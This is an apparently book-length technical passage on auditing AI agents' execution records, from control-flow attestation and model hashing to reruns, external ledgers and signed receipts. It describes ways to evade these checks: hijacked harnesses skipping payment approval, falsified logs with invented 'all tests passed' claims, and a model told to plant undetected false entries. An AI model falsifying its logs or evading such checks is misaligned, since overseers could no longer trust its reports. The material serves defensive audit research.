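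## Comparing a recorded execution with the program that should have run

Even if the recorder and its key are safe in protected hardware, an attacker may have hijacked the harness whose calls it records. Suppose the harness has a bug in the function that reads the supplier's name on an invoice. When a program calls a function, it stores in memory the address to return to afterwards. An overlong name could overwrite that address, making the function return to the code that sends the payment and skip the check for a manager's approval. The recorder would accurately sign a record of `send_payment`. The harness's files would be unchanged, so their hashes would still match the approved version.

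To detect this, the auditor must compare the path the program took with the paths its code allows. In *control-flow attestation*, a protected component monitors the program's jumps, calls and returns and sends an authenticated report to a verifier who has a copy of the program. *C-FLAT* (Abera, Asokan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method for embedded devices, the small computers inside machines such as medical pumps.

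### Hashing the path

The method divides a program into blocks, which are runs of instructions that end in a jump, call or return. A *control-flow graph* shows which blocks can follow which. Here is a simplified program for paying an invoice:

```
A   open the invoice
B   is there another line?       if not, go to F
C   is it over 1,000 euros?      if not, go to E
D   get a manager's approval, add the line to the total, go to B
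E   add the line to the total, go to B
F   send the payment
```

The program has one loop, which starts at B, and one branch inside it, at C. If an invoice has a line for 700 euros and another for 3,500, the program should take the path A B C E B C D B F.

C-FLAT rewrites the program so that every jump, call and return first passes control to a measurement component in Arm's secure world, which the program can't alter. The component keeps a running hash, much like the hash chain in a log:

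h_new = H(h_old ‖ block)

The hash starts at zero, and after nine blocks a single value represents the whole path. The component signs this value together with a random number from the verifier, as a TPM does for a quote. The verifier has already computed the hashes of the permitted paths and looks for a match. If the overlong name sends the program from C straight to F, the path is A B C F, and its hash matches none of the permitted ones.

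### Why loops multiply the valid hashes

If the program had no branch, an invoice with up to 20 lines would have only 21 valid hashes, one for each possible number of lines. But each line can go through either D or E, so an invoice with n lines has 2^n permitted paths. For up to 20 lines, the total is

2^0 + 2^1 + … + 2^20 = 2^21 − 1 = 2,097,151

For up to 50 lines, it is more than two quadrillion, too many for the verifier to compute in advance.

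C-FLAT avoids this by hashing each pass through the loop separately and counting how often each hash occurs. For the two-line invoice, the report would contain:

```
main path    A B F      one hash
loop path    B C E      one hash, seen once
loop path    B C D      one hash, seen once
```

The verifier now needs only three hashes for an invoice of any length, but she can no longer tell what order the passes ran in, because the report would be the same if the larger line came first.

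Loop counts can reveal an attack even when the program takes a permitted path. Abera and colleagues tested C-FLAT on a syringe pump whose software repeats a loop to push out more fluid. In one attack, they changed the variable that sets the dose, which also changed the loop count. The verifier could recognize the wrong dose only if she knew how much fluid the pump should have dispensed. Similarly, if an attacker changed 3,500 to 350 in the invoice program's memory, the program would take a permitted path that skips the manager, and the verifier would need the original invoice to see that the path was wrong.

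The pump's software had only 13,000 instructions, and Abera and colleagues found its valid hashes by running it on sample inputs. In a larger program, such tests would probably miss some rare but legitimate paths, and the verifier would then reject a valid run that followed one of them. The researchers say C-FLAT is not meant for arbitrary complex applications.

### Recording the path itself

A device can also report enough detail for the verifier to retrace the path, so she doesn't need a list of valid hashes. Sun, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *OAT*, combined a short trace with a hash. Their system writes one bit for each yes-or-no branch, and an address for each call or jump whose destination the program computes as it runs. For the two-line invoice, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the trace is:

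```
B yes   C no   B yes   C yes   B no        1 0 1 1 0
```

These five bits preserve the order of the lines, and a 20-line invoice would need only 41 bits. Functions return often, and recording each return would make the trace much longer, so OAT folds the return addresses into a running hash. The verifier steps through the control-flow graph, using the trace to choose a direction at each branch. She also tracks where each function should return and hashes those addresses in the same way. If an attacker has overwritten a return address, the two hashes differ.

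OAT also protects selected variables. When the program stores a value in one of them, the secure world keeps a copy, and when the program next reads the variable, the secure world compares its value with the copy. This would catch an attacker who exploited a memory bug to change the amount from 4,200 to 42,000, even though the program would follow the same path. It would not catch a false amount that the program read from the invoice and stored normally.

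In *TRACES*, Caulfield, Joia Neto and colleagues (2024) kept a fuller log in the secure world, with the destination of every jump that the program's code doesn't fix in advance and counters for simple loops. Their main concern was that a hijacked device might never send its report, so the secure world stops the application and sends the log whenever a timer expires, the log fills up or the application finishes. The application can't continue until the verifier replies. If she finds an attack, she can have the secure world shut the application down or erase it.

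The TRACES prototype authenticates its log with HMAC, so an auditor who wanted to convince a court would need a version that used signatures.

| | C-FLAT | OAT | TRACES |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the device reports | A hash of the path, with separate hashes and counts for loops | A trace of branches and computed jumps, and a hash of returns | A log of all jumps that the code doesn't fix |
| How the verifier checks it | Looks for the hashes in a list | Retraces the path and recomputes the hash | Retraces the path |
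| Size in tests | Up to 1,527 bytes for the syringe pump | 10 to 913 bytes | 56 to 12,900 bytes |
| Added time | 1.2 seconds to dispense 0.5 ml | 2.7% on average | 12.5 to 268 milliseconds per request |

*Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (2026) reports that most new systems send the whole log because working out a long path from a single hash is infeasible.

The low overheads partly reflect the choice of programs. A syringe pump may take an hour to dispense 0.5 ml, so an extra 1.2 seconds hardly matters. The five operations in OAT's tests each took between 2.5 and 10.2 seconds. A binary search used to test TRACES is a better guide to software that branches constantly. Its running time rose from 0.6 to 13.4 milliseconds, excluding the time to send the log.

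### Larger processors and GPUs

Recent work has tried to extend the method beyond embedded devices. *HPCCFA* (2026) describes a system that checks programs in enclaves using performance counters, which many processors already have to count events such as branches. A small, highly privileged program called a security monitor controls the counters, which the enclave can't access. The paper points out that rewriting the program to report its own path would be less secure, because an attacker who controlled the program could alter the measurements before the monitor received them.

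GPUs are harder to trace because they run thousands of threads, or parallel sequences of instructions, at once. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) extended control-flow attestation to software that runs partly on a GPU. In the paper, a "kernel" is a program that the main processor sends to the GPU, not the operating-system kernel. An attacker can hijack a kernel by overwriting a return address, much as on an ordinary processor.

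Nvidia GPUs run threads in groups of 32 that normally execute the same instruction together. WarpGuard therefore writes one record per group. If some threads take a different branch, it writes a separate record for each subgroup.

The verifier needs more than the GPU's path, because an attacker could make the main processor launch the wrong GPU program. In the paper's example, an attacker replaces a robot's obstacle detector with another legitimate model that usually reports no obstacle. For each launch, WarpGuard records a hash of the GPU program, the number of threads, and the place in the main program that launched it. The verifier can then check each launch against a list of what is allowed to run from that place.

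Lindenmeier and colleagues tested eight image-processing networks on a small Nvidia computer. Recording every block made them 15.5 to 120 times slower. Recording only the start of each function made them 1.9 to 6.9 times slower, and one common network still processed about 82 images a second. Most of the overhead came from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording code, so hardware support might reduce it considerably.

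The prototype is far from a complete audit tool. It detected a hijacked GPU program in a test, but the researchers didn't test it on substituted programs and only argued from the design that it would detect them. It records the main processor's execution path but doesn't check it, and a person has to inspect the list of launches. It identifies GPU programs with 64-bit FNV, a fast hash that isn't designed to resist deliberate collisions, so a deployed version should use something like SHA-256. The design relies on the operating system and the GPU drivers being trustworthy, so it offers no protection if the operating system's kernel is compromised.

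### Why the path is less informative for AI software

Many agent harnesses and AI frameworks are written in Python, and the Python interpreter reads their code as data. An attacker who changed that code could skip the manager's approval while the interpreter still followed only permitted paths through its own instructions. A useful check would need to follow the Python functions, and the verifier would need a graph of the harness and all its libraries. Some frameworks also create GPU programs as they run. Lindenmeier and colleagues say that a graph prepared in advance can't cover these programs and leave the problem to future work.

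Concurrent calls also make the comparison harder, because their steps can interleave in many ways. If an agent looks up two suppliers at once and each lookup takes ten steps, there are 184,756 possible orders, and a single running hash would have a different value for each. The recorder can keep a separate hash for each thread, but then the verifier can't determine the order of steps across threads. OAT's prototype handles only single-threaded programs, and TRACES handles only single-core devices.

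The most serious limitation is that the neural network in a typical language model performs nearly the same sequence of multiplications and additions for each token, or word fragment, it produces, whatever the text. A model that answers "pay 4,200 euros" may take almost the same path as one that answers "pay 42,000 euros". Unlike the syringe pump's loop count, which showed the dose, a language model's loop count shows little more than the length of its answer.

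The path doesn't identify the model either. A network's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, are data, so two models with the same structure and different weights can use the same GPU programs in the same order. WarpGuard could detect the substitution in the robot example only if the two models used different GPU programs or launch settings.

The comparison can still work for an agent's tool calls, which involve far fewer steps. Abera and colleagues note that the nodes of a control-flow graph can be whole functions instead of small blocks. The invoice firm can't write a fixed graph for its agent, because the model chooses each action, but it can write rules about the order of calls. One rule might require a supplier lookup before every `send_payment`, and another might require an approval before any payment over 1,000 euros. The auditor could check these rules against the signed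 records without tracing processor instructions. The check would expose the hijacked payment at the start of this section, unless the attacker could also forge an approval record.

### Naming the code and the weights

The path doesn't identify the model, so the record of every model call must identify it. The simplest way is to hash the model's files with the method described earlier for code and include the hash in the record, just as the record of call 3 includes the hash of `send_payment`.

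The hash should cover every file that affects the answer. These include the weights, the model's configuration, the tokenizer (which converts text to tokens) and any template that the harness wraps around the user's text. Changing the template could make the same weights behave quite differently. A compressed copy of the weights needs its own hash, because rounding the numbers to save memory changes the files and can change the answers.

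A hash identifies the files but doesn't show where they came from. The model's developer can sign the hash to show this. The firm checks the signature before loading the model, and the auditor can check it again later. The signature shows that the holder of the developer's key approved those exact files, but not that the model is safe or accurate.

The firm should hash the bytes that it actually loads. If it hashes a file on disk and then opens the file again to load it, someone could swap the file in between. A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each occupies 140 gigabytes, which would take 70 seconds to hash at two gigabytes a second. The firm only has to do this when it loads the model, so hashing adds little time per call. But the hash would not change if an attacker later altered the weights in memory.

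The firm can't do any of this if it uses a model on another company's servers. It can record the model's name from the provider's reply, and a hash if the provider supplies one, but it can't compute the hash itself. It would have to trust the provider or obtain attestation from the provider's hardware.

### Running the model again

If the auditor has the same model and the recorded input, she can run the model on that input again and compare the outputs. This checks the output directly, which the path and the hash of the weights can't do.

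For the invoice run, she would give the model the recorded instructions and invoice text and see whether it again requested a payment of 4,200 euros. She would have to supply the recorded tool results, such as the gateway's "paid", at the points where the model originally received them instead of repeating the tool calls, because running call 3 again would send a second payment.

A match shows that the recorded model produces the recorded output from the recorded input, but not that the input was genuine. If hidden text in the invoice caused the model to make a mistake, the second run should reproduce it. The auditor can then remove the hidden text and see whether the answer changes, which could help her find the cause.

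Even an honest second run may give a different answer, partly because language models often choose tokens at random from a set of likely ones. The firm can deal with this randomness by recording the *seed*, the number that determines the sequence of random choices.

Rounding is harder to control. Computers store fractions and large numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the total. For example, a standard 32-bit floating-point number can't represent 16,777,217:

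```
(16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216
16,777,216 + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218
```

On the first line, the computer rounds away each 1 as it adds it. A GPU splits long sums among many threads, and the order in which it combines their results can depend on the GPU's design, the software version and how many other requests it is processing. The differences are tiny, but a language model scores each possible next token, and when two scores are almost equal, a small difference can change which token it chooses. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the answer may be completely different.

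### Making the results identical

One solution is to remove every source of variation. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that does this for language models. Its GPU programs always add numbers in the same order. Each request specifies the seed, the type of GPU, the driver version and a hash of the software package. The company that runs the model signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the output. Anyone checking the receipt can rerun the request and look for an exact match.

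The developers ran 1,000 prompts on two computers with Nvidia H100 GPUs, for 10,000 runs in total. They hashed the prompt, scores and tokens together.

| Comparison | Matching results |
|---|---|
| Same computer and GPU | 100% |
| Same computer, different number of GPUs of the same type | 100% |
| Different computers, same type of GPU | 100% |
| A100 and H100 GPUs | 0% |

The scores from the two types of GPU differed by only about one part in ten million, but any difference in a score changes the hash, so the 0% doesn't mean that the GPUs always produced different text. The auditor still needs the same type of GPU as the operator, which may be hard to find several years after a disputed payment.

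The slowdown seems modest. Alves and colleagues report that their main GPU routines ran at 95% to 98% of the speed of Nvidia's standard library. They also traced some mismatches during testing to faulty memory, and fixed the problem by turning on error correction. An auditor should therefore rule out a hardware fault before treating a single mismatch as evidence of fraud. All these results come from the service's own developers, so independent tests would make them more convincing.

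EigenAI reruns a request only when someone challenges the result. The operator puts down a deposit and publishes an encrypted copy of each request and answer. Anyone can challenge a result for a limited time. A committee then reruns the request in protected hardware, and the operator loses some of the deposit unless at least two thirds of the committee get the same output.

This makes fraud unprofitable if challenges are frequent enough. Suppose an operator could gain G by cheating, would lose S if caught, and faces a challenge with probability p. Its average gain is

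(1 − p)G − pS

With a possible gain of 42,000 euros, a penalty of one million and a 5% chance of a challenge, the operator would lose an average of 10,100 euros per attempt. The argument assumes that the operator cares about average profit and that someone makes challenges. It also requires at least two thirds of the committee to be honest and the protected hardware to keep the firm's invoices private during a rerun.

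A cryptographic proof that a model ran correctly would remove the need for a rerun. The developers concluded that such proofs are still impractical for the largest language models, because proving one pass through the network takes minutes to hours.

### Allowing small differences

The auditor could instead accept results that are close but not identical, as TOPLOC and DiFR do. TOPLOC compares compact summaries of the numbers inside the network. DiFR can compare the recorded tokens with those a trusted copy of the model would choose using the same seed.

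To stop one reversed choice from spoiling the whole comparison, the auditor can feed the recorded answer up to each token into her copy of the model and check only whether the next recorded token is plausible. If her copy scores two tokens almost equally and the record contains the lower-scoring one, rounding is a reasonable explanation. If the record contains a token to which her copy assigns a very low probability, someone may have edited the answer or used another model. She can check all the tokens in parallel, which is usually much faster than generating the answer again.

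It is difficult to decide how much difference to allow. A strict limit will reject runs of the correct model on different hardware, while a loose one may accept a cheaper, compressed version of the model. An attacker could also use the allowance to choose among plausible tokens. This might hardly matter in an essay, but in call 3 a single token could change the amount or the account number. For payments, the auditor should compare those details with the invoice and the gateway's records even if the model's answer passes the check.

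## Detecting calls that were left out or invented

Retracing a program's path or rerunning its model can't reveal a call that the harness never recorded, because both checks start from the recorded calls. To find a missing call, the auditor needs a record of the same calls from a *second writer*, a party outside the harness. She can then look for calls that appear in only one record.

### A payment missing from the log

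Suppose the harness signs its own log. In call 3 it sends the gateway a request to pay the supplier 4,200 euros, but the reply is slow, so the harness sends the request again. The gateway makes both payments, but the harness records only one. The agent then writes its report, and the log contains the same four chained records as before.

The auditor recomputes the four hashes, and they all match. The harness's signature on h_4 verifies, the sequence numbers run from 1 to 4 without a gap, and h_4 matches the checkpoint that the firm deposited after the run. Nobody has altered the log, but it never included the second payment.

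She then asks the gateway for its own list of the firm's payments:

| Gateway's record | Matching entry in the signed log |
|---|---|
| 10:02:07, payment 7001, 4,200 euros to NL02… | Record 3 |
| 10:02:12, payment 7002, 4,200 euros to NL02… | None |

The second line reveals the payment missing from the log only if she pairs each payment with a different record. If she checked only that the log contained a payment of 4,200 euros to that account, record 3 would match both lines.

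She should also check that every payment in the log appears in the gateway's records. If one doesn't, the payment might have failed, or the harness might have logged a payment it never attempted. A mismatch alone doesn't establish the cause. Here it was a careless retry, but deliberate concealment could leave the same two records.

The list has to come directly from the gateway, since the firm could edit a copy. It also has to cover all the firm's accounts there.

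### Calls that a real harness loses

Dai and colleagues found that calls were missing from the records of an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming agents. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, or adds an argument that the tool doesn't accept, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for another. It saves neither the reply nor the rejection.

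The saved records lacked 37 of the 412 tool calls that GPT-5.5 made, and 19 of its 28 runs were missing at least one. SWE-agent had rejected 35 of the missing calls, so those never ran. The researchers couldn't explain the other two. In the invoice run, a gap like this could hide that the agent had tried to pay someone else.

The rate of misleading records depended on the model as well as the harness. SWE-agent produced 15 misleading records out of 28 with GPT-5.5 and 4 out of 28 with Claude Sonnet 5. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 were misleading, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

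Of the sixteen frameworks that failed the researchers' audit, thirteen keep no suitable record. The other three keep a log that software can only add to, but the harness writes it. Only one of the three adds a checksum. A language model made these judgements by reading the source code and quoting specific lines. A model from a second company gave the same judgement on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no framework that met the standard. The audit left out harnesses without public source code, such as Claude Code.

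The 28 runs with a falsified log showed that a hash chain would not have solved the problem. In 14 of them, the aider harness left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a claim that every test had passed.

### What readers notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether an auditor could detect false records by reading them carefully. They took 115 records of programming runs and removed, rewrote or added one passage in a copy of each. Three language models and a panel of people then judged whether each record had been altered. Each model saw the original and the altered copy in separate sessions.

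| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations, but it also flagged so many genuine records that it was no better than Sonnet at telling altered records from genuine ones. Even Sonnet, which flagged 5% of genuine records, would cause trouble in practice. If one record in a hundred were altered, only about one in eleven of the records Sonnet flagged would be altered.

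The researchers revised their method of making changes until a model given both versions side by side could no longer reliably identify the altered one. Cruder changes might be easier to detect.

Missing replies were especially hard to detect. The researchers asked two of the models directly whether aider's records were faithful. Sonnet doubted 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek doubted 8 of the 14, but also 11 of 14 faithful ones. Sonnet flagged the invented claim about the tests in all 14 records. But when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted that claim as the agent's own report every time.

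The models correctly named the fault the agent had been working on from the records in 74% to 91% of runs, but they were worse at judging their evidence. When they quoted passages to support an answer, they overestimated the share that rested on more than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. An auditor can use a model to find the relevant part of a long log, but shouldn't rely on its assessment that the log is well supported.

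### Keeping a second record

The second record in the study is a ledger kept outside the harness. A proxy records everything that passes between the harness and the model, and other software records the processes that start and the files that change. The ledger has its own hash chain, and a public service timestamps the latest entry. Another small program copies the harness's log as the harness writes it, so comparing the log with the copy will reveal any later edit.

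This arrangement fails if the harness can write to the ledger or reach the model by another route. In 84 runs with GPT-5.5, the researchers closed every network route except the proxy, and the database stopped the harness's account from adding entries as the outside recorder. No connection that bypassed the proxy succeeded. The proxy added about a millisecond to each call.

The ledger took up 2.8 times as much space as the logs it checked, mostly because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the copying program saved each version. The necessary content was only 1.08 times the size of the logs.

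### Matching the two records

A program compares the ledger with the harness's log as follows:

1. It splits both into units. A unit is one piece of text from the model, the arguments of one tool call, or the output of one tool. Every log format needs its own splitting rule, which takes 15 to 26 lines of code.
2. It searches the log for each unit in the ledger. If a unit is missing, the harness left it out.
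3. It searches the ledger for each unit in the log. If a unit is missing there, the harness invented or changed it. The whole unit has to match a single ledger entry, so nobody can assemble a false statement from pieces of two genuine ones.
4. It sets aside differences that have a known, harmless cause. For example, some harnesses record a tool's final output but never send it to the model, so it can't appear in the ledger's copy of the model traffic.

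The exemptions in step 4 depend on a unit's position in the log, not its contents. If particular wording were exempt, a dishonest harness could hide a false entry by using that wording.

Applied to the falsified aider logs, this method found all 14 missing replies and all 14 invented claims.

The test on the 84 GPT-5.5 runs is stronger evidence, because the researchers fixed the rules before the runs began. They made 66 altered copies, and the program detected 64:

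| Alteration | Detected |
|---|---|
| Added a unit | 19 of 19 |
| Rewrote a unit | 16 of 17 |
| Removed a unit | 29 of 30 |

The program raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. It reported missing calls in 15 of them, but SWE-agent had really lost those calls. To check that the rules weren't too lenient, the researchers compared the same records with ledgers from different tasks, and the program flagged all 84. Zero false alarms in 84 records is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%.

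An earlier test shows how much work a new log format can take. In runs with DeepSeek, the program found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records when it used only the exemptions the researchers had named in advance. The false alarms fell to one only after the researchers looked at the records and added more exemptions. A firm that adopts this method should expect a trial period in which people review the false alarms.

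These results don't show that a program is a better reader than a person or a language model. The program had the ledger, but the researchers never tested how well readers find alterations when they have it too.

### What the ledger can miss

The program missed two alterations. One changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in a tool's final output. The harness hadn't sent that output to the model, so the ledger had no copy of the text, only the *exit code*, a number that a program returns to report success or failure.

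Exit codes also helped when a harness gave the model false output. In 11 runs, a modified harness replaced a failing test's output with a passing result before the model or the log received it. The ledger's copy of the model traffic therefore contained the same false result as the log. The exit codes revealed the substitution in all 11 runs and caused no false alarms in 14 runs without tampering.

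Dai and colleagues gave DeepSeek the matching rules and the ledger, and asked it to add a false entry to each of 100 records without being caught. The matching program detected all 65 entries that contained new text but missed all 35 that repeated genuine text, because it checked only whether the text appeared in the ledger. An auditor who let record 3 match both payments would make the same mistake. The researchers then limited how often a log could reuse one ledger entry. The stricter program caught all 50 attempts in the second half of the test, but it also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

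The ledger might miss the invoice firm's second payment. The model asked for one payment and the harness repeated the request on its own, so the model traffic would contain only one call. A web request from inside the harness also doesn't start a process or change a file. To detect the second payment, the firm would need a recorder between the harness and the gateway, or a record from the gateway.

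All the tests used programming tasks of at most seven minutes, so they don't show how well the matching works on the logs of agents that run for days.

### Receipts from the service that received the call

The firm also controls its own ledger and could rewrite it. In the scheme from Figuera, called Sello, the second writer is the service that receives the call. Sello combines four properties:

- The service signs each receipt with its own key.
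- The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it.
- The service publishes the encrypted receipt in a public transparency log with witnesses.
- The owner can find the receipts without help from the agent or its operator.

For call 3, the scheme would work like this:

1. The agent sends the gateway its payment request with an authorization token, which is a signed pass containing the firm's public encryption key. The signature covers the key, so an attacker can't substitute another one.
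2. The gateway checks the token and makes the payment.
3. The gateway writes a receipt with the type of action, the outcome, the time, and hashes of the request and reply.
4. The gateway encrypts the receipt with the firm's key, signs it and submits it to the log. A hash of the token remains readable on the outside.
5. The firm searches the log for that hash. It checks the inclusion proof and the gateway's signature, then decrypts the receipt.

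A dishonest service could issue several receipts for one event, so Sello treats receipts as duplicates if they have the same signing key, token, action, hashes and time to the second. The two payments in the example were five seconds apart, so they would produce two separate receipts. If they had happened within the same second, the firm might have seen only one. The gateway can avoid this by including a different payment number in each reply, which changes the hash.

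In Figuera's tests, a service took about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt. The owner took about 0.28 milliseconds to check one, so checking 100,000 would take about half a minute. Each signed receipt was 467 bytes, whatever the size of the call. The tests ran on a laptop with a simulated log, so these times don't include contacting a real one. A service could submit receipts in the background to avoid delaying calls, but it might lose a receipt if it crashed before sending it.

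When a service withdraws a stolen key, Sello uses the time the log accepted each receipt rather than the date in the receipt, which the thief could have falsified. Forged receipts that reach the log between the theft and the withdrawal still pass.

### When a service does not take part or colludes

If the gateway doesn't use Sello, call 3 has no receipt, and the firm has only its own log. According to Figuera, no services had adopted the protocol as of 2026, and they had little reason to. He suggests that regulators could require receipts, or that payment systems could refuse to settle transactions without them.

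A missing receipt is weak evidence, because the agent may have made no call or may have used a service that doesn't issue receipts. Figuera proposes that certain services publish a regular signal even when the agent hasn't called them, so that a missing signal would be suspicious. He hasn't built this, and an operator could still block the signals.

The script `pay.py` could also leave no receipt at a gateway that does take part. It logs in with a stored password, so the gateway wouldn't receive the token that contains the firm's encryption key. To prevent this, the gateway would have to refuse any payment request without a token.

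A service that colludes with the operator can sign a receipt for a payment that never happened, or hide one that did. The auditor couldn't detect this from a single receipt, but could look for evidence from other parties, such as the supplier's bank, which should also have a record of a real payment. If every party colludes, the scheme can't detect what they invent.

Even if the services are honest, the owner may not receive every receipt. An inclusion proof shows that a receipt is in the log, but not that the log's operator returned every matching receipt. To guard against omissions, the owner could download the whole log, or the service could submit each receipt to several independent logs.

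Sello also assumes that the agent's owner and its operator are different parties, but the invoice firm is both. An auditor who distrusts the firm would depend on it for the tokens and the decryption key, and the firm could withhold a token it had used for an embarrassing payment. She would do better to ask the gateway directly. Figuera suggests encrypting each receipt for a regulator as well as the owner, but this too is still an idea.

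### Signatures from model providers

The model's provider is another outside party to every run. *Beyond Training* rates signing tool calls and reasoning as already deployable, because two of the four providers it examined, Anthropic and Google, have such a feature. It reports that OpenAI checks the structure of tool calls but doesn't sign them, and that AWS logs activity but doesn't sign individual calls.

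The count of two holds for reasoning but seems too high for tool calls. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* describes a signature on each block of reasoning, but in its example of a tool call, the block with the tool's name and arguments has no signature. Some of Claude's replies also have no reasoning block. For example, when a developer forces the model to use a tool, the reply starts with the tool call.

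Anthropic's signature is also unusual because it contains an encrypted copy of the model's full reasoning. Anthropic's server decrypts this copy when a developer sends the block back to continue a conversation. Anthropic's older page *Extended thinking* and AWS's *Thinking encryption* both confirm that the signature is also used to verify that Claude generated the block.

A genuine signature does not guarantee that the readable text beside it is genuine. According to Anthropic's current documentation, developers receive either a summary of Claude's reasoning or an empty field, not the raw reasoning that *Beyond Training* reports they can obtain. The server ignores any text added to an empty field before the block is returned, so a harness could write an invented explanation for call 3 beside a genuine signature and the server would still accept the block.

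Google attaches signatures to function calls. According to Google's *Thought signatures*, its Gemini 3 models reject a request if the first function call in any step of the current turn is missing its signature. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* shows that when the model makes several calls at once, only the first has a signature. The same page lists a special value that developers can use in place of a signature for calls that Google's service didn't generate, such as those from another company's model. Google's service can therefore accept a conversation that includes an invented call.

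Only the provider can check these signatures, so an auditor with the firm's log would have to ask the provider for help, or send the recorded conversation back to the provider's service and see whether the service accepts it. Acceptance would not show that the harness carried out a call, or that it did so only once. The auditor also could not use the signatures to detect that the firm had deleted a whole exchange from its log.

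A provider's stored copies of past calls can be more useful, because an operator who rewrites the ledger cannot change them. Dai and colleagues retrieved copies of all 708 model calls from their 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. When they later tested two more harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls, but all of these matched too.

They requested each copy by its identifier, so an auditor who got the identifiers from the firm would learn nothing about calls the firm had left off its list. She would need the provider to supply a complete list, or at least a total from its billing records to compare with the log.

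## Auditing a signed record step by step

An auditor who has the firm's signed log, its checkpoints and a second writer's record should decide exactly what question the audit will answer before she opens the log. Otherwise, the firm may adjust its claim to fit what she finds. She should expect some checks to fail for innocent reasons, because software updates, wrong clocks and lost records can all look like tampering.

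### Fixing the claim

Zhao calls a claim *auditable* when it specifies four things:

- the policy, and which version of it applies
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records needed to check it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the decision rule

The first test comes from professional assurance work, where a practitioner asks whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence can be obtained before accepting a job. The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this test before anyone reads a record.

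The invoice firm's claim that a manager approves every payment must also be more specific before it can be audited. An auditable claim might cover every payment the agent made on 12 May 2026 under version 2 of the payment policy, which requires a manager to approve each payment over 1,000 euros in advance. Each approval must name the account and the amount, and covers only one payment. The records are the harness's log, the approvals held by an accounting service that another company runs, and the gateway's list of payments.

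Zhao's decision rule allows three verdicts. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that at least one action in its scope broke the policy. It is *supported* if every action in scope complied and there is evidence that the records captured them all. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

Zhao illustrates these verdicts with a firm whose agent sends emails. The firm's policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment beforehand, through a separate authorization server. The approval must name the recipient and the attachment's hash. The auditor compares the agent's log with the server's log and the mail gateway's log:

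| Email | What the records contain | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Matching entries in all three logs, including a prior approval | Complied |
| B | A click on "confirm" in the agent's own chat window, but no approval on the server | Violated the policy, if the server's log is complete |
| C | No approval, but the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration | Undecidable |
| D | A delivery in the gateway's log that is missing from the agent's signed log | Undecidable, because people also use the agent's email account |

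Email B alone contradicts the claim about the whole month. Zhao invented these records for teaching and hasn't tested the method on a real agent.

Supporting a claim takes more evidence than contradicting it. Zhao proves that the firm's own log is never enough to support a claim, however well the firm signs and chains it, because the firm could have left out a violation. The auditor also needs an independent record in which a violation would have appeared.

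### Obtaining the keys and checking their dates

The auditor should get the firm's public keys from its contract, a witness or another source outside the log. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how software can look up an authorization server's signing keys at an address the server publishes. Such an address may list only the current keys, so the auditor should save dated copies during the period she will audit.

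The same draft recommends short-lived credentials for agents and requires each to have an expiry time, so most of the keys in an old log will have expired by the time of the audit. An expired key is acceptable if it was valid when it signed. The auditor can confirm this from a checkpoint made before the key expired, because the record must already have existed by then. The date in the record isn't sufficient evidence, because someone with an old key could write any date.

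If a key was revoked because it was stolen, the auditor should trust only signatures shown to have existed before the earliest time at which the theft could have happened. If an intruder copied the key at 09:00 and the firm revoked it at 18:00, a signature from noon may be the intruder's, even if a checkpoint shows that it existed before 18:00.

Key rotation can look like forgery. If the firm changed keys and the auditor has only the old one, every signature made after the change will fail verification. She should ask for the new key and for evidence that the firm announced it through an outside channel before using it. The old key's signature on the new one is weaker evidence, because anyone who stole the old key could have made it.

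### Recomputing the hashes

The auditor should keep the received files untouched and work on a copy. For each record in the copy, she rebuilds the canonical form, hashes it and compares the result with the stored value.

If a hash doesn't match, the auditor should first suspect the encoder. An update might have changed how the firm's software writes values such as "é" or 4200.0. If so, every record containing such a value will fail from the date of the update. She can test this by encoding the record again with the older or newer version. If either version reproduces a hash that an outside checkpoint covers, nobody has altered the contents, because an attacker would have needed a hash collision to get the same result.

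If no version works, the bytes have changed, though a failing disk could be the cause. If a backup matches the checkpoint, she can continue with the original contents even if she never finds the cause.

### Checking the signatures, sequence and times

Next she verifies each signature, checks the sequence numbers for gaps and repeats, and recomputes the chain up to each checkpoint.

A gap in the records may mean that someone deleted a record or that a busy machine lost it. Linux's count of lost audit records helps distinguish the two. If five kernel records are missing and the count rose by five, overload is a plausible explanation. But an attacker can overload a machine on purpose, and a compromised kernel can report any count. The auditor should treat the contents of the gap as unknown in either case. Claims about that period cannot be settled unless an outside record covers it.

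If sequence numbers start again from 1, the recorder may simply have restarted. A well-designed log begins each session with a signed record that contains the previous session's last hash.

A conflict with a checkpoint can have an innocent cause. Suppose the firm's server fails on Tuesday afternoon and an administrator restores Monday night's backup. The recorder continues from Monday's last hash, so its new records conflict with Tuesday morning's checkpoint, just as they would after a deliberate fork. The auditor can ask the hosting company whether it restored the machine, and ask the firm for the missing records from the failed disk. If the firm can't produce them, she has an explanation for the conflict but still doesn't know what happened on Tuesday morning.

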